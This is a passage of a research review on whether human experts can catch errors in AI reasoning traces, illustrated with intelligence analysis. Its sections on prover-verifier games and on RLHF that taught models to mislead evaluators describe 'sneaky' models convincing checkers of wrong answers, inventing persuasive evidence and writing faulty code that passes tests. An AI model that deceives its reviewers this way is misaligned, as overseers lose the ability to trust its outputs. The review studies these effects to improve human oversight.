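Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Training it only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with school mathematics problems. As training went on, the model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

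The researchers' alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns them for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the new solutions included, and the game repeats.

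Although people took no part in the game, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end they judged these solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many more errors people caught. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

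The gain came with a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The checkable model solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with about 80 per cent for one trained only to be correct.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other turns its solution into a checkable form with the same answer. The pair got 56.9 per cent of test problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0 per cent), while a single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

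Kim and Lee's method makes the display less faithful by design, because a reviewer would be reading a new argument for an answer that another model had already reached. They call a translation faithful when it ends with the solver's answer, which it did in 99.8 per cent of cases. The solver's answer was wrong for more than two problems in five.

### Training for human approval

Companies often train language models on human ratings, usually with a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training could teach a model to sound right even when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long stories. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python to judge answers the model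 wrote before and after such training. The table covers only problems the model got wrong both times.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were right only slightly more often, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

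The readers had three minutes per question, but the story was roughly 3,700 words long and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, so acceptance rates might be lower among analysts with time to check the source.

In a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast more serious doubt on the result. They examined the original code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that, by a language model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered. The model that gave the ratings was not given the stories at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its ratings only by making its answers sound better.

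When they repeated the training with general ratings, full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its ratings rose. Part of the original effect may therefore have depended on the older model. They didn't repeat the human study, the training with task-specific ratings or the programming experiment, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

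Wen and colleagues' results with human evaluators still show that training can make wrong answers much harder to spot. They are weak evidence that ordinary training does this, because a developer would normally let the model see the material it is asked about. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is.

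### Judging the argument on its merits

A reasoning trace may be useful even if it doesn't match what the system computed. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explaining how a model reasoned from letting someone verify its solution, and they consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high. Verification is enough for a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how its author found it.

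Arguments in analytic judgement only make a conclusion more or less likely, and they depend on which evidence is included. A model that had already concluded a port would close could cite three true reports supporting that conclusion and leave out four against it, and an analyst checking the displayed steps would find nothing false.

A sound-looking argument should reassure an expert less if the system often produces equally sound-looking arguments for wrong answers. Suppose the system is right 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, and she finds no fault in 90 per cent of its arguments for right answers and 30 per cent of those for wrong ones. Finding no fault then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. If training makes the wrong arguments more persuasive, so that she finds no fault in 65 per cent of them, the ratio drops to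 about 1.4, and finding no fault raises her confidence only to about 85 per cent. If she found no fault equally often in both kinds of argument, she would learn nothing from reading them about whether the answer was right.

The hidden influence may be the analyst's own stated expectation. Suppose she writes in her request that she expects the port to close, and this raises the system's estimate to 69 per cent, but the trace cites only newspaper reports. If she takes the estimate as independent support for her view, she counts her own opinion twice. Checking the cited reports would not reveal this, though she might discover it by asking again without saying what she expects.

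## What has been tested in intelligence analysis?

Intelligence agencies already ask analysts to set out their reasoning so that other people can check it. Researchers have tested whether reviewers agree about the quality of a report, whether a more detailed display makes analysts more accurate, and whether soldiers write better answers with an AI search tool. None of these experiments compared how often analysts caught an AI system's errors with and without seeing its reasoning steps.

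### Reasoning written for review

ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, officially Intelligence Community Directive 203, define "likely" and "unlikely". The directive followed two failures by American agencies, which did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reports that several inquiries put most of the blame on the agencies. In 2004 Congress passed a law calling for common standards and an ombudsman to check finished reports against them.

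The directive contains nine standards for sound analytic work. Four of them matter most to a reader looking for faults in an argument, and the port closure shows what they require:

- **Sources.** The report describes how good and how credible its sources are, which should reveal that one newspaper copied the other.
- **Uncertainty.** The report gives the probability of a closure and explains why the analyst isn't more certain.
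- **Evidence, assumptions and judgements.** The report separates what the newspapers printed from what the analyst assumes and what she concludes.
- **Alternatives.** The report considers other explanations, for example that the government is only threatening a closure to win a concession.

An open pipeline would ideally show the same things, but a reviewer can find a fault without changing the outcome. This happened before the Iraq war. An informant code-named Curve Ball was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq could make biological weapons in mobile plants. As Marcoci and colleagues recount, the only American intelligence official who had met him told the CIA of doubts about his credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curve Ball had said.

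The directive also tells analysts to use techniques that expose and reduce their own biases. Many agencies teach "structured analytic techniques", which require analysts to write out their thinking so that others can criticise it. People hope for much the same benefit from visible AI reasoning, but there is little evidence that the techniques work. Marcoci and colleagues cite Coulthart's review of 12 such techniques, which found that researchers had studied only six and produced credible work on three, of which only one had worked consistently.

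They also cite a warning by Chang and colleagues that dividing a judgement into simpler ones gives people more chances to make errors, which can accumulate. Suppose two analysts estimate the probability of the port closure from prior odds and two likelihood ratios. If one sets each of the three numbers 1.5 times as high as the other, her final odds will be about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

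### Do reviewers agree about the same report?

In two experiments, Marcoci and colleagues tested whether reviewers who apply the directive's criteria to the same report reach the same verdict. If reviewers disagree, the result of a review depends on who does it. The team describes this as the first empirical study of the criteria. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, funded the work.

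The reviewers were postgraduate students in London who were familiar with marking schemes but had no background in intelligence. They rated reports people had written about invented intelligence problems. Each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, so the task was simpler than real analysis. The rating form was a slightly shortened version of the one ODNI's reviewers use. It had eight criteria, each worth up to three points, for a maximum of 24.

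In the first experiment, students studied the form for about half an hour and then rated two reports each. In the second, new students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report, and then each rated one report alone.

The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation among ratings of a single report with the variation among all the ratings. It is 1 if everyone who rates a report gives it the same score, and about 0 if two ratings of the same report differ as much as ratings of different reports. Marcoci and colleagues treat values below 0.40 as poor and above 0.60 as good.

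| | No practice | After group practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Agreement, with three reviewers per report | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| 95% confidence interval for agreement | −0.330 to 0.654 | −0.101 to 0.894 |
| Average gap between two reviewers' scores | 5.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators' ratings | 0.293 | 0.614 |

The agreement figure after practice covers only the ten reports that had three reviewers.

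Practice seems to have helped, but both confidence intervals include zero, so neither experiment rules out a complete lack of agreement. The researchers chose the 13 reports for the second experiment because agreement on them had been lowest, so the ratings would probably have come closer together the second time even without practice. This can't explain much of the improvement, though, because the average gap on those reports had been 5.6 points, hardly more than the 5.4 for the full set.

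The agreement figures describe the average of three reviewers' scores. A standard formula converts such a figure, A, into the reliability of one reviewer working alone:

reliability of one reviewer = A / (3 − 2 × A)

After practice, this gives 0.612 / 1.776, or about 0.34, which still counts as poor. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess a report alone. ODNI's practice is closer to what they recommend, because two reviewers rate each report separately and discuss their ratings, and a third checks the result.

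With practice, reviewers agreed more on how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives. They still disagreed substantially about its description of sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgements. Disagreement about the sources and logic is a problem because a reviewer would need to look at both to find the fault in the port estimate.

Agreement also depended on how the ratings were combined. The figures in the table come from adding up the points. When the researchers instead required a report to be good enough on every criterion to reach a given level, agreement without practice fell to about zero. Under that rule, one reviewer's low mark on one criterion can lower the overall rating of the report. An organisation that rejected an AI assessment whenever a reviewer faulted a single step might see similar inconsistency.

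These experiments show how consistently people grade reasoning, not whether they can find errors in it. The researchers planted no faults, and two reviewers could agree that the sourcing was "good" while both missed a copied article. Disagreement can be useful if one reviewer notices a fault the others miss. The correlation with the experienced evaluators comes closest to a test of correctness, but those evaluators belonged to the team that developed the platform on which people wrote the reports.

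A high grade also doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. Reviewers grade the criterion about accurate judgements as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", which seem to describe how firmly the report states its judgements. Marcoci and colleagues left it to later research to test whether reports that meet the standards are right more often.

### Letting analysts choose how much explanation they see

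*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports two sets of experiments on AI advice. It was published by the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. In the first set, 103 and then 157 online workers looked at posters for invented films and decided, with advice from an AI system, whether to produce them. People the experimenter had led to feel inexpert followed the advice more often when its format changed between practice and the real task, for example from words to percentages. The "right" decision was whatever most other people had chosen, so the experiments can't show whether anyone caught an error.

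The second set of experiments used intelligence staff. In the first, 75 imagery analysts counted the four-door saloon cars in four blurry satellite images. An AI system supposedly counted them too. One group saw only the AI's count, while a second group saw a table of six statistical models, each with its count, coefficients and several measures of how well it fitted the data. Hood told the second group to prefer the model with the lowest values on two of those measures.

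Analysts who saw the table averaged 3.9 counting errors, compared with 6.1 for those who saw only a number. The difference was statistically significant, although only 47 of the 75 analysts finished the task. The answers from analysts who saw the table were no closer to the AI system's advice, so relying more on that advice can't explain why they made fewer errors.

The table also couldn't have helped them check the advice in the way an open pipeline is meant to, because it didn't show which cars had been counted. In fact, no system had counted any. Hood had generated the advice at random around the right number. He suggests that people worked harder. One possible reason is that the six models' counts differed widely. In the example he prints, they range from 4 to 26, which would encourage most people to count for themselves.

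The participants in the next experiment were 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who had to count the spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Half could choose between the simple number and the table, and 68 per cent of that half preferred the number.

People given no choice of display again did better with the table. Those given a choice did about as well as the people assigned the table, whichever display they picked. Hood concludes that offering a choice may matter more than adding explanation. However, 55 of the 62 people with a choice finished the task, but only 28 of the 62 without one did. This is good evidence that a choice keeps people working, but it weakens the comparison of accuracy. The 28 who finished without a choice may have been unusually careful, if the least careful people gave up, or unusually weak,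 if the ablest lost patience. Hood also prints the same averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for counting errors and for how much people said they relied on the advice, so at least one of these pairs is probably a mistake.

Hood could have measured how well people catch errors, because the random advice was sometimes nearly right and sometimes far off. This would have meant checking whether people moved away from the advice more when it was worse, and whether the table helped them do so. But he reports only overall accuracy and the average distance between people's answers and the advice.

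### Soldiers with an AI search tool

A German experiment came closer to an intelligence analyst's work. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 29 soldiers, whom they describe as students without professional experience of military analysis. The soldiers had 30 minutes to report on the April 2017 poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. Western governments held that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that a conventional bomb had hit an insurgent gas store. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful, and another third had nothing to do with the attack.

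Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered whole questions, cited its sources, summarised articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Both groups answered 21 questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and then judged how probable various statements were. Seven experienced analysts did the same task with the keyword search and no time limit, taking almost four hours on average. Their answers served as the standard.

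The soldiers with the AI tool scored over six and a half points higher on the questions, which were worth one to three points each. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts', but the soldiers were no more confident in those estimates. The benefit was clearest for questions with short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400". For questions that called for an argument, Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference.

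The experiment compared having an AI tool with not having one, so it did not test the effect of showing or hiding the tool's steps. Two trick questions did provide a limited test of error-catching. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was "none". The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without any release of gas, and the articles contained none. The AI search answered both questions incorrectly. According to the researchers, it always finds some passage that could answer the question.

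Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers repeated the wrong answers. The group with the AI tool did better than the other group on all but one question, so it must have done better on at least one of the two trick questions. Some soldiers may have opened the cited article and seen that it didn't support the answer. But soldiers in the other group may have run out of time, since scores in both groups fell towards the end. Publishing the answers to those two questions would help settle the matter, even with such small groups.

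### Human review is the plan, but few have tested it

Open-source intelligence is drawn from publicly or commercially available information, such as news reports and social media. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in this and related fields. They recommend that language models help to collect and sort material, while analysts remain responsible for checking it, writing the report and supporting decisions.

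The findings of Palmieri and colleagues show that little is known about whether analysts can do the checking. Most of the research concerns collection and analysis, with far less on verification and reporting, and evaluation by human analysts is "largely absent". More than twenty of the studies mention hallucination, in which a model makes up information, as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurred in a complete system for open-source intelligence. That study found a rate of 4 per cent, under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

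Even if only 4 per cent of a system's answers contained an invention, a report that drew on 30 answers would have about a 71 per cent chance of including at least one invention, assuming they occurred independently. Inventions that rare could also be harder to catch, because people tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right.

The survey also describes two benchmarks that would lead a reviewer to opposite conclusions about how far to trust a system. In one, GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 per cent. In the other, models had to sort reports, search for background and draft an assessment, as analysts do. None of the models described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept, though newer models might do better.

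Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had tested agentic systems, which choose their own tools and next steps, only in benign conditions. But real adversaries plant false information. If an opponent placed the same false story on five websites, a system could accurately list five sources, and a reviewer might think the conclusion was better supported. Palmieri and colleagues selected the 74 studies in their survey partly by judgement, so they may have missed some evaluations.

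### An argument laid out for comparison

Some designers are trying to give analysts a better display than a long trace. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, present a system that breaks the contents of documents into parts of an argument and shows how they connect. It uses a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which has six roles:

| Role | Example from the port estimate |
|---|---|
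| Claim | The government will close the port within a month. |
| Grounds | A newspaper reports that ministers have agreed to a closure. |
| Warrant | This newspaper is usually right about such decisions. |
| Backing | It correctly reported most of the earlier closures. |
| Qualifier | The closure is likely, but not certain. |
| Rebuttal | The closure may not happen if the dock workers end their strike. |

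The warrant is the rule that makes the evidence relevant, and people often leave it unstated. Reviewers in the experiment by Park and colleagues found missing premises much harder to notice than contradictions or inventions. A display with a place for the warrant could make a missing premise visible. It also lets analysts disagree more precisely, for example by accepting that the newspaper printed the story while questioning whether the newspaper is usually right.

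GroundWork keeps a fixed record of what the system extracted from the documents, separate from the analyst's working argument, which she builds from that record and her own additions. She can trace each part to its source and mark it as confirmed, questioned or rejected. The language model can suggest changes, but they don't enter the working argument until she accepts them.

That rule gives her control over the argument but does not ensure that she checks anything. A model can supply a plausible sentence as the warrant, and she can accept it as readily as the radiologists accepted wrong categories. The links between parts have a similar weakness, because the fixed record can mark two claims as reporting the same finding but cannot mark one report as relying on another. The analyst can add such a link to her working argument, but only if she already knows about the dependence.

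Vink and colleagues evaluated GroundWork with four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, and worked through three scenarios themselves, one of them about intelligence. The professionals distinguished between the role of a piece of evidence in an argument and how much weight it deserved, which depended on its authority, credibility and age. They also found that a fixed structure sometimes conflicted with the way they worked. These findings are useful for design, but none of the four was an intelligence analyst, and a study of that size can't establish how many errors the display helps people catch.

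## How can review be organised so that experts check the steps?

An organisation that asks experts to check every step may get more false alarms than real errors. It can reduce false alarms by sending experts only some of the steps, and it can also change what they see before they decide. The approach with the best experimental support is to have people think about a case before they see the AI system's answer. However, this prevents only some of their overreliance on the AI, and it seems to make them more willing to reject good advice too.

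### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a pipeline has five steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and errors in different steps are independent. All five steps are then right in 77 per cent of its assessments (0.95⁵). An expert reviewing the assessments catches 70 per cent of the faulty assessments, but she also wrongly objects to 8 per cent of sound steps. She therefore objects to at least one step in 34 per cent of the sound assessments (1 − 0.92⁵).

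She therefore objects rightly to about 16 assessments and wrongly to about 26. Only 37.5 per cent of her objections are right, so colleagues who have to rework the assessments she sends back may soon stop taking her objections seriously.

That result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. In Lim and colleagues' experiment with six reasoning formats, people wrongly doubted only about 2 per cent of the steps in plain traces. At that rate the expert would raise about 7 false alarms instead of 26, and 68 per cent of her objections would be right. But those traces contained simple arithmetic and logic, and an expert has more reason to hesitate over how much weight to give a newspaper report.

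The calculation also ignores the fact that real errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a document early on may repeat the mistake in later steps. It doesn't account for faulty steps that leave the conclusion correct, and it credits the expert for any faulty assessment she sends back, even if she blamed the wrong step.

Now suppose she reviews only the two steps the system is least certain about. If its uncertainty is a good guide, those two steps might each be right 90 per cent of the time and the other three 98.5 per cent, so 77 per cent of assessments would still be entirely right. The table is based on the assumption that she catches 70 per cent of the assessments with a fault in a step she reviews. It leaves out the few faulty assessments she would send back by luck.

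| Steps reviewed | Faulty assessments caught | Faulty assessments missed | False alarms | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 16 | 7 | 26 | 37.5% |
| Two least certain, with a good uncertainty signal | 13 | 9 | 12 | 53% |
| Two least certain, with a useless uncertainty signal | 7 | 16 | 12 | 36% |

If the system's uncertainty is a good signal of its errors, the expert does 40 per cent of the work, raises half as many false alarms and misses two or three more faulty assessments than before. She misses more than twice as many faulty assessments as before if the signal is useless. An organisation should therefore test whether the system's uncertainty predicts its errors before it lets experts skip steps.

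She could also start with the steps that most affect the conclusion. In the port estimate, changing the prior from 20 to 22 per cent would raise the answer only from 69 to 72 per cent, but correcting the claim that the two reports are independent would lower it to 43. Designers can find such steps by changing each one in turn and recalculating, as long as the system uses the steps it displays. A step with a 3 per cent chance of being wrong deserves more of her time than one with a 10 per cent chance if an error in the first would do ten times the harm.

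Neither way of choosing steps will lead her to a step the system left out, because a missing step has no uncertainty score and nothing to recalculate.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions because they make people think when they make a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether these functions also reduce overreliance on AI.

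In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the system was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

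The system listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who checked the list could see its errors. Whenever it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. For a plate of chicken, broccoli and rice, for example, the list might have left out the rice.

| Questions on which the AI system was wrong | No AI system | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
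| Found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the system suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best complete replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's performance by 41 percentage points when they appeared immediately. The forcing designs reduced this loss by a substantial 19 points, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI system.

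Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs (57 per cent) as without them (56 per cent). So the designs probably made people slightly worse on questions where the suggestion was right. Since three quarters of the suggestions were right, the averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. This estimate is rough because the published averages include statistical adjustments.

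The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting or clicking a button. People found the forcing designs more complex. The more people trusted the system, the more often they followed its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, but the difference was clear only for the complete replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, which was the step the system got wrong. The gain was 21 points for those who enjoy mental effort and 17 for the others.

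In a test closer to expert work, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared radiologists who saw AI findings at the start with radiologists who first recorded a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer, so the method avoids a common objection. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A hospital that relies on disagreement to trigger a closer look would therefore lose some of the benefit of having radiologists decide first.

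Forcing does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies. In the hiring and fact-checking experiments, everyone committed to an answer first, but the system's reasoning still moved some of them towards the system's answer.

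Judging first probably works best when reviewers have good grounds for their own judgement. A radiologist who has already described a mass can compare her description with the system's, but a reviewer who guessed has little reason to defend the guess.

Cognitive forcing can also target the steps instead of the answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 214 people who used an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan listing its proposed steps, and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, others about what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group about both.

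The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Answering both kinds brought no clear benefit and may have done harm.

This result is promising for analytic review because reviewers often miss premises that a trace leaves out, and asking about assumptions prompts them to look for those premises. An analyst who has to write down what the port estimate assumes about the two newspapers may well think to check whether one copied the other. However, Ghosh and colleagues tested plans for writing tasks, where the reviewer mostly has to judge whether the system has understood the request, and checking evidence about the world may be harder.

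### How an AI analysis could narrow the search

Judging before seeing the AI's answer may matter most for errors of omission. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) proposes a mathematical model to explain why, using the example of safety engineers listing the ways a machine could hurt someone. Suppose the machine is a robot that cares for elderly people at home, and an AI system lists collisions and mechanical failures but overlooks what happens when a person with dementia ignores a warning signal. An engineer who starts from that list may check every item and never think of dementia.

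The model is a theory, and its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and the AI system finds 65 per cent. When she reviews the system's list instead of making her own, four things reduce her chance of finding a hazard that the system missed:

- The list shapes her idea of what counts as a hazard (multiply by 0.8).
- She spends most of her time checking listed items, which leaves little for searching (multiply by 0.3).
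- She drops some of her own findings because the system didn't mention them (multiply by 0.7).
- Managers see how fast the system works and give her less time (multiply by 0.6).

Her chance falls from 85 per cent to 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or just under 9 per cent. Together, she and the system find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 68 per cent of the hazards,

which is 17 points fewer than she would find alone. Siddique compares this with other ways of dividing the work:

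| Arrangement | Hazards found in the model |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| AI system lists hazards, then one engineer reviews the list | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI system does only formatting and similar tasks | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI system work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer lists hazards, then the AI system suggests additions | 90% |

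The loss comes entirely from the assumed factors. If seeing the list had no effect on the engineer, the pair would find 95 per cent of the hazards. The most influential assumption is the factor of 0.3, which assumes that an engineer with 30 per cent of the search time is 30 per cent as successful. That seems too pessimistic, since she would probably think of the most obvious missing hazards in the first few minutes. But even with a factor of 0.8, the pair would find only 73 per cent.

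The 88 per cent for separate work also comes from using three engineers instead of one. By the same formula, three engineers without an AI system would find almost exactly as many hazards. The model counts only missed hazards, so it leaves out the time engineers spend on false hazards.

The model is useful mainly because researchers can measure its factors. For example, they could give some engineers an AI-written hazard list with known gaps and others a blank page, then compare how many of the missing hazards each group finds.

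### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

An interface can leave out its recommendation altogether, as status displays in cockpits do. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a version of this for AI systems, called "evaluative AI". The person picks a hypothesis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending one. An analyst could ask for the evidence for and against a port closure, then ask the same about an empty threat.

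Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight = log(probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. With natural logarithms, a newspaper report with a ratio of 3 has a weight of about 1.1. Adding weights is the same as multiplying ratios, so an analyst can easily see which items contribute most, and she can discount any of them. In an example from Le and colleagues, a skin-cancer system assigns a large weight to dense hair in the photograph, which a clinician would ignore.

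Online participants decided whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence, but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction.

People who saw the evidence on all three prices made better decisions than both other groups. They relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation, but rejected right ones slightly more often. They rejected fewer right predictions than people who saw evidence for only the hidden prediction. Hiding the answer therefore seems to work better when people also see the evidence on every option.

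Participants who saw evidence on every option also focused more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge. This could be a problem when the evidence is wrong. The system treated the features of a house as independent, although a well-built house probably tends to have a good kitchen too. If so, the system counted some evidence twice, as in the port estimate. A reader who adds up the displayed weights will repeat such an error even if the recommendation is removed.

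A related design is meant for security analysts, who decide whether alerts about a company's computer networks are real attacks. Each alert comes with dozens of measurements. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built an assistant that learns from past investigations which measurements are worth looking at. They had no records from real analysts, so they trained it on simulated ones.

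They then tested it with 13 people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion-detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions. In all three, the screen showed evidence for and against every type of event and recommended none.

| | All measurements | Only those ContextBuddy selected | Free to switch between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts classified correctly | 34 of 52 | 45 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
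| Harmless events the classifier had called attacks, classified correctly | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

Participants were faster and more accurate when they saw less information. Seven of the 11 additional right answers came from harmless events that the underlying classifier had mistaken for attacks, so the selection helped some people overcome an AI error. But with 13 participants and one such event per person in each condition, the result could depend on a couple of unusual alerts. Being free to switch did not help, possibly because that condition always came last, when people may have been tired.

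Because every condition showed evidence for and against, the experiment tests the effect of selecting evidence, not of leaving out a recommendation. The study doesn't address the risk that ContextBuddy might hide the one measurement that reveals an attack, leaving the analyst like someone reading a trace with a missing premise. Singh and colleagues plan to test ContextBuddy with professional analysts, who may be better at noticing when evidence is missing.

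### A second model that flags suspect steps

A machine can also read the steps first and point the expert to the doubtful ones. In 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT. People had inserted bugs into code and described them, and the model learned from these examples. In OpenAI's tests it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

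Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, apply the idea to reasoning traces. Their program works in four stages:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim.
2. It works out which earlier sentences each claim depends on.
3. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and flags a claim if the sources conflict or if it finds none.
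4. It translates each inference into formal logic and uses a solver, a program that tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises.

In one example, a trace calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, and the factual check should flag that sentence. The next step, subtracting 1992 from 2025, follows correctly from the previous one, so the interface marks it as sound but affected by an earlier error.

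The logic check flags unstated assumptions. If the port estimate multiplied two ratios without saying that the reports were independent, the solver would report that the result doesn't follow. But ordinary writing leaves out many harmless assumptions, and the solver flags those too.

The researchers tested the program on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that human annotators had labelled. On average it found 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of its flags were correct. For every ten errors in a trace, the program would find about eight and add roughly 18 false flags, while GPT-5 would find six or seven and add about nine. Chen and colleagues prefer to find more errors, since a person can dismiss a false flag more quickly than search a long trace for a missed error.

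That is reasonable if she keeps reading critically. The danger is that she comes to rely on the flags and stops reading the other steps. The share of errors she catches is then

share the program flags × share of the flagged errors she recognises

Suppose an expert would catch 70 per cent of errors by reading everything herself. If a program flags 80 per cent of them and she looks only at its flags, she has to recognise at least 87.5 per cent of the flagged errors to do as well as before. Two false flags for every real one could make her more dismissive of the flags. The British breast-screening readers seem to have relied on AI prompts to decide where to look, and they missed many of the cancers the system did not mark.

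A flagging model may also miss the same errors as the model it checks. In the study by Li and colleagues, three language models unanimously accepted a false report of a security flaw, so none of them would have flagged it.

Sixteen people tried the program's interface, which draws the links between steps and shows how an error spreads. One of them, a mathematics student, followed a wrong answer back through a 97-step trace to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But the study had no comparison group, and its published results are ratings and comments, not counts of errors found. Some participants wanted the flags to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence. That would help, because a claim may be true even if a web search finds no source for it.

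### Planting known errors

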